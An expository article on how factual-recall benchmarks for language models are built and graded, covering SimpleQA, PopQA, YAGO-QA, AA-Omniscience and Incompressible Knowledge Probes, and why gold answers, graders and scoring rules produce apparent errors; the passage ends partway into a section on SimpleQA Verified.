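# Testing what language models remember: gold answers, answer matching and the sources of apparent error

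## What a test of factual recall measures

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and many of the facts in that writing become encoded in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Factual recall, also called parametric knowledge, means the facts, such as the capital of Mongolia, that a model can state from its weights alone, without search or supplied documents. Researchers measure it by asking the model questions, comparing its replies with an answer key and counting the matches.

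When a model's reply disagrees with the answer key, the model may lack the fact, the key may be wrong or out of date, or the model may have stated the right fact in a form that the marking rules do not accept. A plain score counts all three as errors.

### Closed-book questions

A closed-book question is one the model must answer without tools or source text. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) used the term for a test in which the model sees only the question, and compared it to an exam for which the student must memorise everything beforehand.

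Researchers test recall without search because a test with search switched on largely measures searching. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that models with tools answer the 1,000 short factual questions in their benchmark, *SimpleQA Verified*, almost perfectly. Without tools, the best of the thirteen models they tested scored 55.6 out of 100 and the weakest 11.1. Search can also hide differences between models, because a single score mixes what each model recalled with what it found. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of AI agents that search the web, also tested models without any tools. On one set of questions, BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 had the highest score without tools but gained only 28.5 points from searching, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4 without tools and gained 49.4.

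A right answer in a closed-book test cannot have come from retrieval, but it is imperfect evidence of memory because the model may have guessed. For example, a model trained on no text about a particular Icelandic poet can guess Reykjavík as the poet's birthplace and will sometimes be right.

### From quiz questions to SimpleQA

The early question sets were designed to test whether a program could find an answer in a document, not whether it could recall one. For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected about 95,000 questions and answers from quiz websites and attached documents to search for the answers. The best program they tried got 40% right, against roughly 80% for a human reader. For *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) took real queries to Google's search engine, and annotators marked the answer to each on a Wikipedia page. Roberts and colleagues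 later used the questions from both sets without the documents. By then, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, had already tested what models store in their weights, using a test called LAMA. They took many of their facts from Wikidata, a knowledge graph, which is a database of facts stored as subject, relation and object. They turned each fact into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and measured how highly the model ranked the right word to fill it.

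By 2024 the older question sets no longer distinguished between strong models. Quiz questions and popular searches mostly concern facts that many web pages repeat, which is probably why models trained on the web could answer so many of them. When every strong model scores near the top, the remaining differences are small, and errors in the answer key can outweigh them. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) judged TriviaQA and Natural Questions too easy and introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions chosen for difficulty. Question writers saw replies from four OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one reply was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o then answered 38.2% correctly and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%.

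SimpleQA Verified is a smaller and cleaner selection from SimpleQA, and Haas and colleagues again preferred questions that leading models missed. Because many of the easy questions were discarded, a score of 55% does not mean that a model recalls 55% of the facts people ask about. The set remains useful for ranking models. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports scores of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer's report on its own models, six strong models score between 36.9% and 75.6%.

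### The five parts of the measurement

Every test of factual recall has five parts: a source, a question with its gold answer, the model's reply, a grader and a score. To see how they connect, suppose that a Marrowby University received its charter in 1871 and taught its first students in 1874.

The source is the reference work that test makers take the fact from. It may be an encyclopedia, a knowledge graph or an official table. Very often it is Wikipedia, which was a source for about 3,500 of the SimpleQA questions. Google DeepMind built the closed-book part of its newer suite only from questions that can be answered from Wikipedia, reasoning that developers routinely train models on it. For Marrowby, the source is an encyclopedia entry that gives 1871 as the founding year.

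A question writer uses the encyclopedia entry to write a question, "What is the founding year of Marrowby University?", and a gold answer, 1871. A gold answer is the reference answer, or set of acceptable answers, that the grader uses to mark a reply. It may include aliases, which are other accepted names for the same thing, such as an abbreviation or a former name. Wei and colleagues told their writers to ask only questions with a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time. A writer could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both Chicago and the name of a law firm would be correct, and had to ask for the city or the company instead. The Marrowby question breaks this rule, but a writer who has read only the encyclopedia entry could not notice. Questions about foundings are not rare in SimpleQA, where Haas and colleagues counted 119 about Colombian municipalities.

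The model then replies in free text: "The founding year of Marrowby University is 1874."

The grader decides whether the reply agrees with the gold answer. The grader can be a mechanical rule such as exact match, which accepts a reply only if it equals a gold answer after simple clean-up of case, punctuation and articles. SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified use an LLM grader, a language model prompted to make this decision. It marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last mark is for a reply that commits to no answer, such as a refusal or an unresolved list of candidates. Graders make both false negatives, where they mark a right answer wrong, and false positives, where they mark a wrong answer right. In the Marrowby case, the grader marks the reply incorrect because 1874 is not 1871.

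The last step is to combine all the marks into a score. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. Wei and colleagues also computed the share correct among the questions a model attempted, and combined the two figures into an F-score, their harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower figure. Other scores subtract points for wrong guesses. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or abstained from answering. The Marrowby reply counts against the model on all of these measures.

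### Six reasons for a wrong mark

In this invented case, the model's answer was historically correct. It gave the year the university's first students arrived, while the encyclopedia's editors used the year of the charter. These variations show how the same answer could receive the same mark in quite different circumstances.

| Reason | How the reply "1874" comes to count as wrong |
|---|---|
| Failed recall | The question asks for the year of the charter. That year is 1871, and the model does not produce it. |
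| Faulty gold answer | The charter in fact dates from 1874. An editor typed 1871 by mistake, and the question writer copied it. |
| Changed fact | Last year the university merged with an older college and adopted that college's founding year, 1871. The model learned from earlier text. |
| Different convention | The gold answer follows the charter and the reply follows the start of teaching. Both dates are accurate. |
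| Grader mistake | The gold answer allows both 1871 and 1874, and the LLM grader overlooks the second. |
| Scoring or format rule | The gold answer allows both years, but the grader is exact match, and the model wrote a sentence where the key has a bare number. |

Researchers call the third case an outdated answer, meaning a reply that was true earlier but not at the date the question is about. The fourth case involves a reporting convention, a choice about how to define or state a value that changes the number or name but not the underlying fact.

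Error attribution means identifying which of these causes produced a wrong mark. It requires evidence from outside the reply, because the reply is the same in every row. Failed recall and a different convention are especially hard to tell apart. A model that confuses Marrowby with another university and answers 1874 by chance gives the same reply as a well-informed model using a different convention. Asking the model what happened at Marrowby in 1871 might reveal the cause, but the usual test has no follow-up questions.

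The share of answers marked wrong that are actually wrong varies widely between tests. Roberts and colleagues read 150 replies to Natural Questions that the automatic procedure had rejected, and judged only 62% of them wrong. Another 13.3% differed from the key only in phrasing, as when the model gave the full name of the actress Kate Mulgrew. A further 13.3% were right answers missing from the key. The remaining 11.3% answered questions that can't be settled without a date or other context. One such question asked for the secretary of state for Northern Ireland. The gold answer was Karen Bradley, and the model named her predecessor, James Brokenshire. Joshi and colleagues examined 100 replies marked wrong from a much weaker program, and found only three faulty gold answers and three valid answers missing from the key.

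As models improve, defective questions may account for a growing share of their apparent errors. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions in SimpleQA are defective. At that rate, defects could explain at most three wrong marks on a 100-question test. Three would be 5% of the wrong marks for a model that scores 40, but 30% for a model that scores 90.

### Agreement with a reference is not truth

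A grader of this sort checks whether an answer agrees with a reference, not whether it is true. If the reference is an encyclopedia that misprints the date on a charter, the grader marks the misprint correct and the charter's date wrong. Reputable references also contradict one another. Wei and colleagues found that history.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) uses closed-book questions about little-known facts that have several verified accounts, and its grader counts recall as complete only if the model gives all of the accounts and adds nothing false.

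Many statements have no usable reference. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models from three families write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a sample of the claims against Wikipedia and selected web sources. The evidence supported 68.4% of the claims in a random sample and could not settle 30.5%. The unsettled claims may be obscure facts or plausible inventions, and a test whose gold answers come from standard reference works leaves them out.

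A recall score depends on all five parts, and changing any of them can change the score even when the model's weights stay the same. When Haas and colleagues repaired or removed questions with conflicting sources, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 56.5. Rewriting the numeric gold answers to allow a margin of error, without changing the list of questions, raised it to 58.4. The wording of the question also affects the score. Petroni and colleagues got better results for some relations with a different sentence template, and concluded that their test gives only a lower bound on what a model knows.

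Even a general instruction can greatly change how often a model answers. In *SimpleQA Verified*, the research group Epoch AI reports that in its own runs of the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions when they were asked without added instructions. In August 2026 the group began telling models that a wrong guess would not be penalized, and the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1% among the models it tested again. Recall can also depend on whether a model reasons before it replies. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compares the same models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off, because their stored knowledge is the same in both settings. According to its subtitle, reasoning "unlocked" that knowledge, so a model that leaves a fact out of one reply may still have it stored in its weights.

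The choice of grader can affect a score more than any of this. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) graded the same answers from OpenAI's InstructGPT to 301 questions in several ways. The model scored 12.6% by exact match, 77.1% with an LLM grader and 71.4% with human judges. Much of the gap between exact match and the other two arose because InstructGPT often answered in long sentences.

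Even after every reply has been graded, the choice of score can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 34.4% of all questions correctly, compared with 19.2% for Claude Opus 4, which left nearly two thirds of the questions unanswered. Of the questions each model attempted, GPT-4o got 35.5% right and Claude Opus 4 got 54.1% right.

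## Building questions and gold answers from reference works

Before testing a model, a test maker has to choose a reference work, decide which of its facts to ask about and write down which answers will count as correct. The three common methods are to fill question templates from a knowledge graph, pay people to write questions, or have a language model write them from documents.

### Templates filled from a knowledge graph

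A knowledge graph stores facts in a form that is easy to turn into questions and answers. One triple in Wikidata has the film *Black* as its subject, "director" as its relation and Sanjay Leela Bhansali as its object. Inserting the subject into the template "Who was the director of ___?" produces a question, and the object is its gold answer. The same template works for every other film in the graph.

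Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used this method to build PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions. They wanted to know how recall depends on a subject's popularity, but existing question sets were mostly about popular subjects. They chose 16 relations, such as occupation, place of birth, author and capital, and wrote a template for each by hand. Then they sampled triples from Wikidata and recorded each subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. The gold answer is the set of all objects that Wikidata lists for the subject and relation, so if it lists two directors for a film, either name is correct.

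Most entities in Wikidata are obscure, and a purely random sample would have contained too few popular ones to study. Mallen and colleagues therefore favored popular subjects when sampling. For each candidate triple, they drew a random number R between 0 and 1 and kept the triple only if f > exp(8R − 6), where f is how often the subject's names occur in an 800-megabyte sample of web text. If f is a simple count, a triple is always rejected if its subject never occurs, has a 75% chance of being kept if its subject occurs once, and is always kept if its subject occurs eight or more times. They also stopped sampling a relation once it had 2,000 triples.

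Page views are a proxy for how often a subject appears in the training data. Counting that directly takes a lot of computing, and developers often keep their training data private. Later evidence suggests that page views are a fair but loose guide. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compares them with the probability that 22 models assign to the names of entities. It reports an average rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement, with a range of 0.51 to 0.85 across models.

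Filling in a template without checking the results produces some bad questions. One PopQA question is "In what country is Pierre?" It refers to the city in South Dakota but doesn't specify this, and OpenAI's GPT-3 answered France. Other questions are too easy to guess. A person's name often gives away their nationality, and a model that answers "red" to every question about colour will be right fairly often. Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy on the "country" relation was high and hardly depended on popularity, which suggests that the models were using clues in the names.

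Kalo and Fichtel (2022), in *KAMEL*, made a similar complaint about LAMA, the early fill-in-the-gap test, where they thought educated guesses explained much of the good performance. Their own set also comes from Wikidata, but it allows answers several words long and leaves out triples in which the subject's name contains the answer. For example, nobody needs to remember that the planet Kepler-88c orbits Kepler-88. Kalo and Fichtel report that recent models reached an F1 score of 52.9% on LAMA but only 17.6% on KAMEL. (F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it gives.)

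Wikidata contains errors that no question template can fix. In early experiments for *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) noticed that Wikidata gives a politician's party as "independent politician", which is not a party, and lists a scientist's fellowship of an academy as an award. A model could give a sensible answer and be marked wrong. They therefore built their own question set, YAGO-QA, from triples in YAGO, a smaller knowledge graph derived from Wikidata by imposing logical constraints. Some constraints limit what kind of thing can be the subject or object of a relation, so that only a political party can be listed as someone's party. Others limit the number of objects, so that a person cannot have two places of birth. Together, the constraints remove about 28% of Wikidata's triples.

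El Hamdani and colleagues chose 50 relations and sampled 400 subjects for each, or as few as 200 when YAGO didn't have 400. They kept only entities with a Wikipedia page, because these are more likely to appear in models' training data, and left out relations whose values are dates or codes. To guard against outdated facts in YAGO, they checked that every fact also appeared in Wikidata. This produced 19,137 questions with 38,374 answers. Each answer has one standard name, taken from a Wikipedia title, so "PSG" becomes "Paris Saint-Germain". One name per answer is enough only because their method also restricts the names a model can write.

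These precautions catch only some errors. Because YAGO comes from Wikidata, the cross-check can expose a fact that Wikidata's editors have since removed, but an error that is still in Wikidata will usually be in both. The constraints can rule out an object of the wrong kind, but not the wrong director for a film, since both directors are people. A correct triple can also make a poor question. For the relation "located in or next to body of water", the YAGO-QA template is "What does [S] neighbor?", and the name of a nearby town would be a reasonable answer. El Hamdani and colleagues include sample questions and answers for the same relation in the prompt, which probably helps the model interpret the question as intended.

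### Questions written by people

Human question writers can notice that a name such as "Pierre" is ambiguous. OpenAI hired people to browse the web and write questions for SimpleQA, each of which had to have a single answer that would never change (*Introducing SimpleQA*, 2024). Wei and colleagues gave them detailed rules for meeting both requirements. Writers had to ask for the year or date of an event, not "when" it happened. A question about Meredith's partner in the TV series *Grey's Anatomy* had to name a season, because the answer could change as new episodes came out. Wei and colleagues forbade adding "as of 2023" to the question because they considered it contrived. Every question also had to be answerable by the end of 2023, so that the test would be fair to models with different training cutoffs.

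Questions that satisfy these rules tend to be very specific. One asks for the full name of the woman the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985, and another asks for the US television station on which a Canadian reality series first appeared.

The writer supplied a link to a page supporting the answer. OpenAI's ChatGPT then checked the question for broken rules, such as a missing unit of measurement, and Wei and colleagues sent faulty questions back for revision. A second person answered each question without seeing the first answer and judged whether it met both requirements. Wei and colleagues discarded the question if the two answers differed or the second person judged that it failed either requirement. They also required the two people's links, two to four in total, to include at least two different websites.

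Having a second person answer each question helps check the question as well as the gold answer, because two people who read an unclear question differently will often give different answers. The check is weaker when both people rely on the same mistaken page. Even two different websites may not be independent sources, since many sites copy from Wikipedia.

The difficulty rule required at least one of four OpenAI models to answer a question wrongly. At first, all four were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end of the project, Wei and colleagues replaced one of them with the weaker GPT-3.5. This loosened the rule by admitting questions that only GPT-3.5 missed, which gave smaller models some questions they could answer.

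### Questions written by a model from documents

Writing thousands of specialist questions by hand is slow and would require many experts. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) automated the work in *AA-Omniscience*, a set of 6,000 questions built for the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The team chose these fields partly for their economic importance, since together they account for 44% of US wages.

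The source texts are official documentation and well-recognised publications, in their latest versions where possible. A question-writing agent, a program built around OpenAI's GPT-5, reads a text, drafts questions from it, and revises or removes the bad ones. The questions should be hard enough that only an expert would know the answer. Each question must have a single, short answer in a stated format and include all the context needed to answer it. It should also test knowledge of the subject rather than of the particular document.

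The last requirement is needed because a writer with a page open can easily write questions about the page itself. One draft question was what error occurs "in the example of super.prop", which makes sense only to someone reading the same JavaScript documentation. The agent changed it to which type of error results from using the delete operator on super.prop. It added the court (the Privy Council) and the year (2020) to a vague question about a contract law case on remoteness of damage. It removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because nobody would need to know that.

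Jackson and colleagues then tested models from many developers on the questions and used the results to keep the set difficult. People review and validate the questions, but the described procedure doesn't include a second person answering each one blind, as SimpleQA's does. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's writing style could favour models in the same family, and that all the questions are in English, with many sources from English-speaking countries. They have published only 10% of the set, to prevent developers from training models on the rest.

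### A test with seven levels of obscurity

Developers of closed models do not disclose how many parameters their models have. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tries to estimate the number from how many obscure facts a model can recall. The estimate requires questions that range in difficulty from facts the smallest models know to facts the largest do not. The test (IKP) has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200.

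GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions without any source text. Li asked it for batches of 50 candidates, told it how obscure they should be, and varied the region and subject from batch to batch. About 82% of its candidates fell in the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty Li had asked for. GPT-5 supplied none of the final questions in the three hardest tiers.

Li argues that a model cannot write questions beyond its own knowledge, because each question needs a correct answer and a model working from memory can supply one only for a fact it can recall. Otherwise it has to make something up. Having another model check the answer, as Li did with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, does not remove this limit, because the checker's knowledge is limited too. But this limit cannot fully explain the 82%. GPT-5 later answered 44% of the questions in the sixth tier, so it could recall many facts far more obscure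 than the ones it proposed. A model asked for obscure facts seems to produce mostly familiar ones, even when it can recall more obscure ones.

Li used databases for harder questions. 557 of them came from Wikidata, and at first these were mainly about the founding years of universities, journals, museums, bridges, sports clubs and places. Li sampled these entities by Wikipedia page views and took the gold answers from Wikidata.

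Another 345 questions are about computer scientists. Li took their names from two public research indexes, DBLP and OpenAlex, and grouped them by citation count, from tens of thousands down to 10–50. Each question asks for the person's subfield and for one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. Without the second part, a model that had no information about Dan Schatzberg could guess "computer architecture" and be right. Li derived the subfield from the venues where each person publishes, and compiled a list of works, employers and collaborators that the grader could accept as evidence. Li left out machine-learning researchers, whose work is unusually prominent in training data, and people with very common names.

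The remaining 97 questions were mostly written by hand.

Li sorted questions into seven tiers by giving them to six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly, or to the seventh tier if all six miss it. Li dropped any question that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong, because it was probably ambiguous. This removed about 15% of the candidates.

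| Tier | Landmark model | From GPT-5 | From Wikidata | On researchers | By hand | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 166 | 6 | 0 | 28 | Capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 152 | 5 | 0 | 43 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 51 | 94 | 35 | 20 | Founding year of Hunan Normal University |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 32 | 111 | 51 | 6 | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park |
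| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | Founding year of Eliot, Maine |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 0 | 141 | 59 | 0 | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia |
| 7 | None | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | Where the river Bolshaya Khopa flows |

The tiers measure obscurity well on average, but each question's tier depends on single replies from a few models. The year of the Battle of Hastings, which English schoolchildren learn, is in the third tier, so under Li's rule the landmark with 7.6 billion parameters must have got it wrong. The rule also raises the landmarks' scores in the tiers they were used to define. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 94% in the sixth tier because Li filled it with questions the model could answer, so Li leaves the model out of the size estimates.

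Many of the Wikidata questions were ambiguous in the same way as the one about Pierre. "In what year was Putnam founded?" could refer to a town in Connecticut or a county in Florida. Li added a distinguishing detail from a different field of the database, such as a country, year or publisher. Many paintings share the same religious subjects, so a question about who painted "The Virgin of Carmel" also gives the year, 1522. The year identifies the painting without naming the painter.

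Even so, the extra detail can make a question easier. Of the seventh-tier candidates that Li clarified in this way, about 30% moved to the fifth tier when the landmark models were rerun on them. The models may already have stored those facts but failed to identify what the question was about. But a detail can also narrow the possible answers. If a question says that the Bolshaya Khopa is in Russia's Arkhangelsk Oblast, someone who has never heard of it can guess one of the larger rivers there.

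### One fact, from database entry to finished question

The fifth-tier question about Eliot, Maine shows the work a triple needs before use. The triple's subject is Eliot, its relation is "inception" and its object is 1810.

A question must word the relation to suit its subject. Wikidata uses "inception" for the beginning of almost anything, so a single question template will not work. Li's questions ask when a town was "founded" and when a journal was "first published".

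The writer must next decide whether the question needs a date. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes what a Wikidata entry can have besides its triple: qualifiers, which add details such as the period for which a fact holds, references, and a rank of preferred, normal or deprecated. In the November 2025 copy of Wikidata used for the paper, 36% of 1.7 billion entries had a qualifier and 72% had a reference. If the question were about the head of Eliot's local government, the writer would have to take the dates from the qualifier and ask who held the post in a particular year. The question here asks for a founding year, which does not change, so it needs no date.

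Both the subject and the answer have to be checked for uniqueness. "Eliot" alone might be a person or another place, so the question specifies the town of Eliot in York County, Maine. The location comes from another field and does not reveal the founding year. Wikidata sometimes lists several founding dates for the same thing. Li then uses the date with the most references, and drops the question if this does not resolve the conflict.

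A question should not ask for more precision than the source contains, since a database may store a date to the day, the year or only the century. The question here asks for a year, and a reply with a full date in 1810 would also be correct.

A gold answer that is a year hardly needs aliases, but if the question had asked which county Eliot is in, the gold answer would have to include both "York" and "York County".

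The finished question is "In what year was the town of Eliot in York County, Maine founded?", with the gold answer 1810. Kimi K2.5 answered it correctly and the four smaller landmark models did not, which put the question in the fifth tier. None of these steps settles whether "founded" refers to the arrival of the first settlers or to the town's legal incorporation, which may come much later.

### What each method favours

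All three methods favour things that people have already written about. YAGO-QA requires a Wikipedia page, and PopQA's sampling rule favours names that are common on the web. Among the Wikidata facts that Shen and colleagues could match with text in Wikipedia, 58% concern people, places or organisations. About 77% of the people are men, and 52% of the subjects with map coordinates are in Europe or North America.

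Page views measure a subject's popularity, not how obscure a particular fact about it is, so two questions with equal page views can differ greatly in difficulty. For the most widely covered entities in IKP, Li found that models got 73% of questions about names right but only 47% of those about founding years. For the least covered, the figures were 30% and 26%. Founding years were harder than prominence would suggest for towns and easier for journals. Li thinks this is because every citation of an article repeats information about the journal, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page.

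Test makers also choose facts that are easy to ask about and mark. Nearly a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates and another quarter are people's names. In the three hardest tiers of IKP, 43% of the questions are about computer scientists, for whom there are excellent public indexes. Human question writers also repeat themselves and favour certain topics, and Haas and colleagues later had to remove near-duplicates from SimpleQA and rebalance its topics. A model might do well on all these sets and still know little about why a war began or how a trade is practised, because such knowledge rarely fits into a short, fixed answer.

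Choosing questions because current models fail them can also be unfair to the models used to filter them. Wei and colleagues were somewhat reassured that SimpleQA was also hard for Anthropic's models, which had no part in selecting the questions. Jackson and colleagues reduced the risk by testing their questions on models from many developers.

A more serious problem is that a question with a wrong gold answer looks like a hard question. Suppose a test maker starts with 1,000 questions, of which 30 have wrong gold answers, and keeps only those that a certain model misses. If the model can answer 80% of the 970 sound questions, it misses 194 of them. It also appears to miss all 30 faulty ones, unless it makes the same mistake as the key. The final set then has 224 questions, of which 13% are faulty, compared with 3% at the start. SimpleQA's second answerer removes many such questions, because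 that check comes after the test of difficulty. In IKP, they would collect in the seventh tier. When Li later corrected some of the gold answers there, all of those questions moved down to the fifth.

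## Errors in gold answers and how they are repaired

### A third opinion on SimpleQA

Two people had already agreed on every gold answer in SimpleQA when Wei and colleagues had a third person answer a random 1,000 of the questions. The LLM grader marked 94.4% of the third person's answers as matching the gold answers, and Wei and colleagues then read the other 56. In 15 cases, the grader had marked a correct answer wrong. In seven, the third person had given an incomplete answer, such as only a year when the question asked for the month as well. In six, they had misread their source. The remaining 28 cases had faults in the question or gold answer. These make up 2.8% of the sample, so OpenAI estimates the error rate of the whole set at about 3%.

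Many of the faulty questions had more than one defensible answer. One asked for the distance between two cities without specifying whether by road or by air. Another asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was at the Pacific National Exhibition, which showed it in both 2014 and 2015.

The 3% figure is probably a little low. A sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, but two other weaknesses would both cause errors to be missed. The third person may have relied on the same mistaken source as the first two, and Wei and colleagues assumed that the grader never accepted an answer that differed in meaning from the key.

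### Li's audit of the Wikidata questions

Faults are more common among questions that a program has filled in from a database. After a first round of testing, Li checked the Wikidata questions in IKP's three hardest tiers against Wikipedia and primary sources, and sorted the faults into five kinds. The released set has 341 Wikidata questions in those tiers.

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
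| Wikidata is wrong | It dates Makran Medical College to 2015, and Wikipedia to 2017 | Correct the gold answer |
| Li's program took the wrong value | It stored 1905, a date for the building, for the George Eastman Museum, where Wikidata has 1947 | Correct the gold answer |
| The question fits several things | "Stone Bridge", "Maritime Museum", "Madonna and Child" | Add a distinguishing detail |
| The fact is in dispute | Wikidata places Loaita Cay in Vietnam, but China and the Philippines also claim it | Drop the question or keep Wikidata's answer |
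| Several answers are right | The Cinémathèque de Tanger has three founders | Accept any of them |

Many of Wikidata's own errors are facts that were once right. Li found that about 75% of the headquarters facts were out of date. Wikidata still placed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, although it had moved to San Jose in 2019, and Vista Outdoor in Clearfield, although it had moved to Anoka. In other entries, a field means something unexpected. The "creator" of a sculpture is often the foundry that cast it, so Wikidata credited Susse Frères with Giacometti's *L'Homme qui marche I* and Eugène Rudier with Bourdelle's *Monument to Alvear*. The Thai place Na Klang, whose name means "middle field", was listed as being named after itself. Some entries are mistaken, such as the one that credited the screenplay of *Lady Snowblood* to Kazuo Kamimura, who illustrated the original manga, instead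 of Norio Osada.

Ambiguous names were the most common fault, affecting about 12% of the questions. The obscure subject of a question often shares its name with a famous one. "Norwich" could be a town in Vermont or the much better known city in England, and "St. Lawrence University" could be in Kampala or New York State. A model that answers for the famous one is marked wrong only because it chose the likelier reading.

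Gold answers about disputed facts are harder to repair, because adding detail to the question won't settle the dispute. Li dropped the question about Loaita Cay. Wikidata also lists Cape Plaka, in Crimea, under Ukraine, and Mount Ashley under the United Kingdom, although the mountain is on South Georgia, a separate British territory. If Li keeps such a question, the model must give Wikidata's answer to be marked correct.

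The five kinds overlap, although Li presents them as mutually exclusive. Li files the film *Twenty-Four Eyes* under questions with several right answers because Wikidata credits the screenplay to Sakae Tsuboi. But Tsuboi wrote the novel, and the director, Keisuke Kinoshita, wrote the screenplay. This looks like the same mistake as with *Lady Snowblood*, and accepting either name would credit a wrong answer.

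Before the audit, every Wikidata question in the two hardest tiers asked for a founding year. Li replaced about half of them with other kinds of facts, and found that 33% to 46% of the more varied candidates failed a web check. All the questions about where a river ends passed, as did about 95% of founding years, 75% of founders, 70% of sculptors, half of screenwriters and a quarter of headquarters. Attributions of paintings were right about 70% of the time, but nearly all the obscure paintings shared a title with others. Li made only about 120 web checks across ten types of fact, so each rate is based on about a dozen cases. Even so, a test maker who wants more varied questions should expect to spend more time checking them.

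Li made 119 changes: 4 corrected gold answers, 64 reworded questions and 51 replacements. Li also repaired the questions about computer scientists. Sixteen of the names in the hardest tier did not belong to any computer scientist Li could find, because the research index had led to a chemist, a virologist or some other researcher. These questions were in the hardest tier because no model could have answered them correctly. Li replaced the names with those of real computer scientists.

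A later automatic audit looked for names that were still ambiguous. It flagged a question about a researcher if someone with exactly the same name and at least 100 citations was at a different institution. It flagged a Wikidata question if two or more items of the same type shared a name and nothing in the question distinguished them. The audit flagged 59 researchers and 29 Wikidata items. Adding one handwritten question whose answer Li already knew to be wrong brought the total to 89 of the 1,400 questions, or 6.4%.

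Removing the questions with ambiguous names made little difference to Li's estimates of model size, which come from a line fitted to the scores of 93 open models whose sizes are public. The share of the variation in scores that the line explains (R²) rose from 0.900 to 0.910. The 90% margin on an estimate narrowed from a factor of 3.45 in either direction to 3.20, and the estimates for leading models moved by less than 5%. Ambiguous names probably lowered most models' scores by a similar amount. But the automatic audit did not check whether gold answers were true, so it does not show whether wrong gold answers also have little effect on the estimates.

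### Contradictions within Wikipedia

When Wikidata and Wikipedia disagreed about Makran Medical College, Li used Wikipedia's date, as most test makers would, but Wikipedia also contradicts itself. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) measured how often in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. They built a program, CLAIRE, that takes one statement from Wikipedia, searches the rest of the encyclopedia for contradicting text and shows the results to a person. CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen statements, and people confirmed that 23 of those, or 3.3% of the 700 (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%), conflicted with something elsewhere in Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues treat this figure as a minimum because CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

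For example, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the French title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in another article dated the title's creation to 1492, the year of his birth. A question writer who had read only that table would have written a wrong gold answer and cited a source that supported it.

Semnani and colleagues then collected 331 contradicted statements and classified them. More than half involved numbers, and 23% of the total were discrepancies of a single unit, often in a year. These errors matter for closed-book tests, which ask for many dates and usually accept only one year. About 11% came from different definitions of the same term, so both statements could be true. Even when the contradiction is real, one of the two statements is often correct, so the share of statements that are wrong may be lower than 3.3%. However, that figure leaves out errors that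 no other article contradicts.

Contradictions within Wikipedia carry over into tests built from it. Semnani and colleagues found that 4.0% of the answers in AmbigQA, a question set in which each question is meant to have a unique answer, conflicted with another passage in the same copy of Wikipedia. A model that had learned the fact from that other passage would be marked wrong.

Wikipedia's editors tag some of the contradictions they find. *WikiContradict* (2024) built 253 examples from about 1,200 tagged articles, but Semnani and colleagues found that editors had since resolved many of the tagged cases. Their program for detecting contradictions is not accurate enough to replace human checking. Given one contradicted and one uncontradicted statement from its test set, it ranked them in the right order 75.1% of the time. It often confused people or things with the same name, and it treated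 harmless rounding as a contradiction.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) wrote questions from about 5,000 Wikipedia facts, used Google Search to look for other plausible answers, and discarded 10.6% of the questions as vague or as having more than one answer. It then reversed the remaining questions, so that the old answer became the subject, and filtering removed another 13.1% of the facts. Reversing a clear question can make it unclear. For example, a person has only one birthplace, but many people are born in the same town.

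### From SimpleQA to SimpleQA Verified

Haas and colleagues reduced SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000. Some of their steps repaired gold answers, while others changed which topics the test covers or how hard it is. They recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score after each step.

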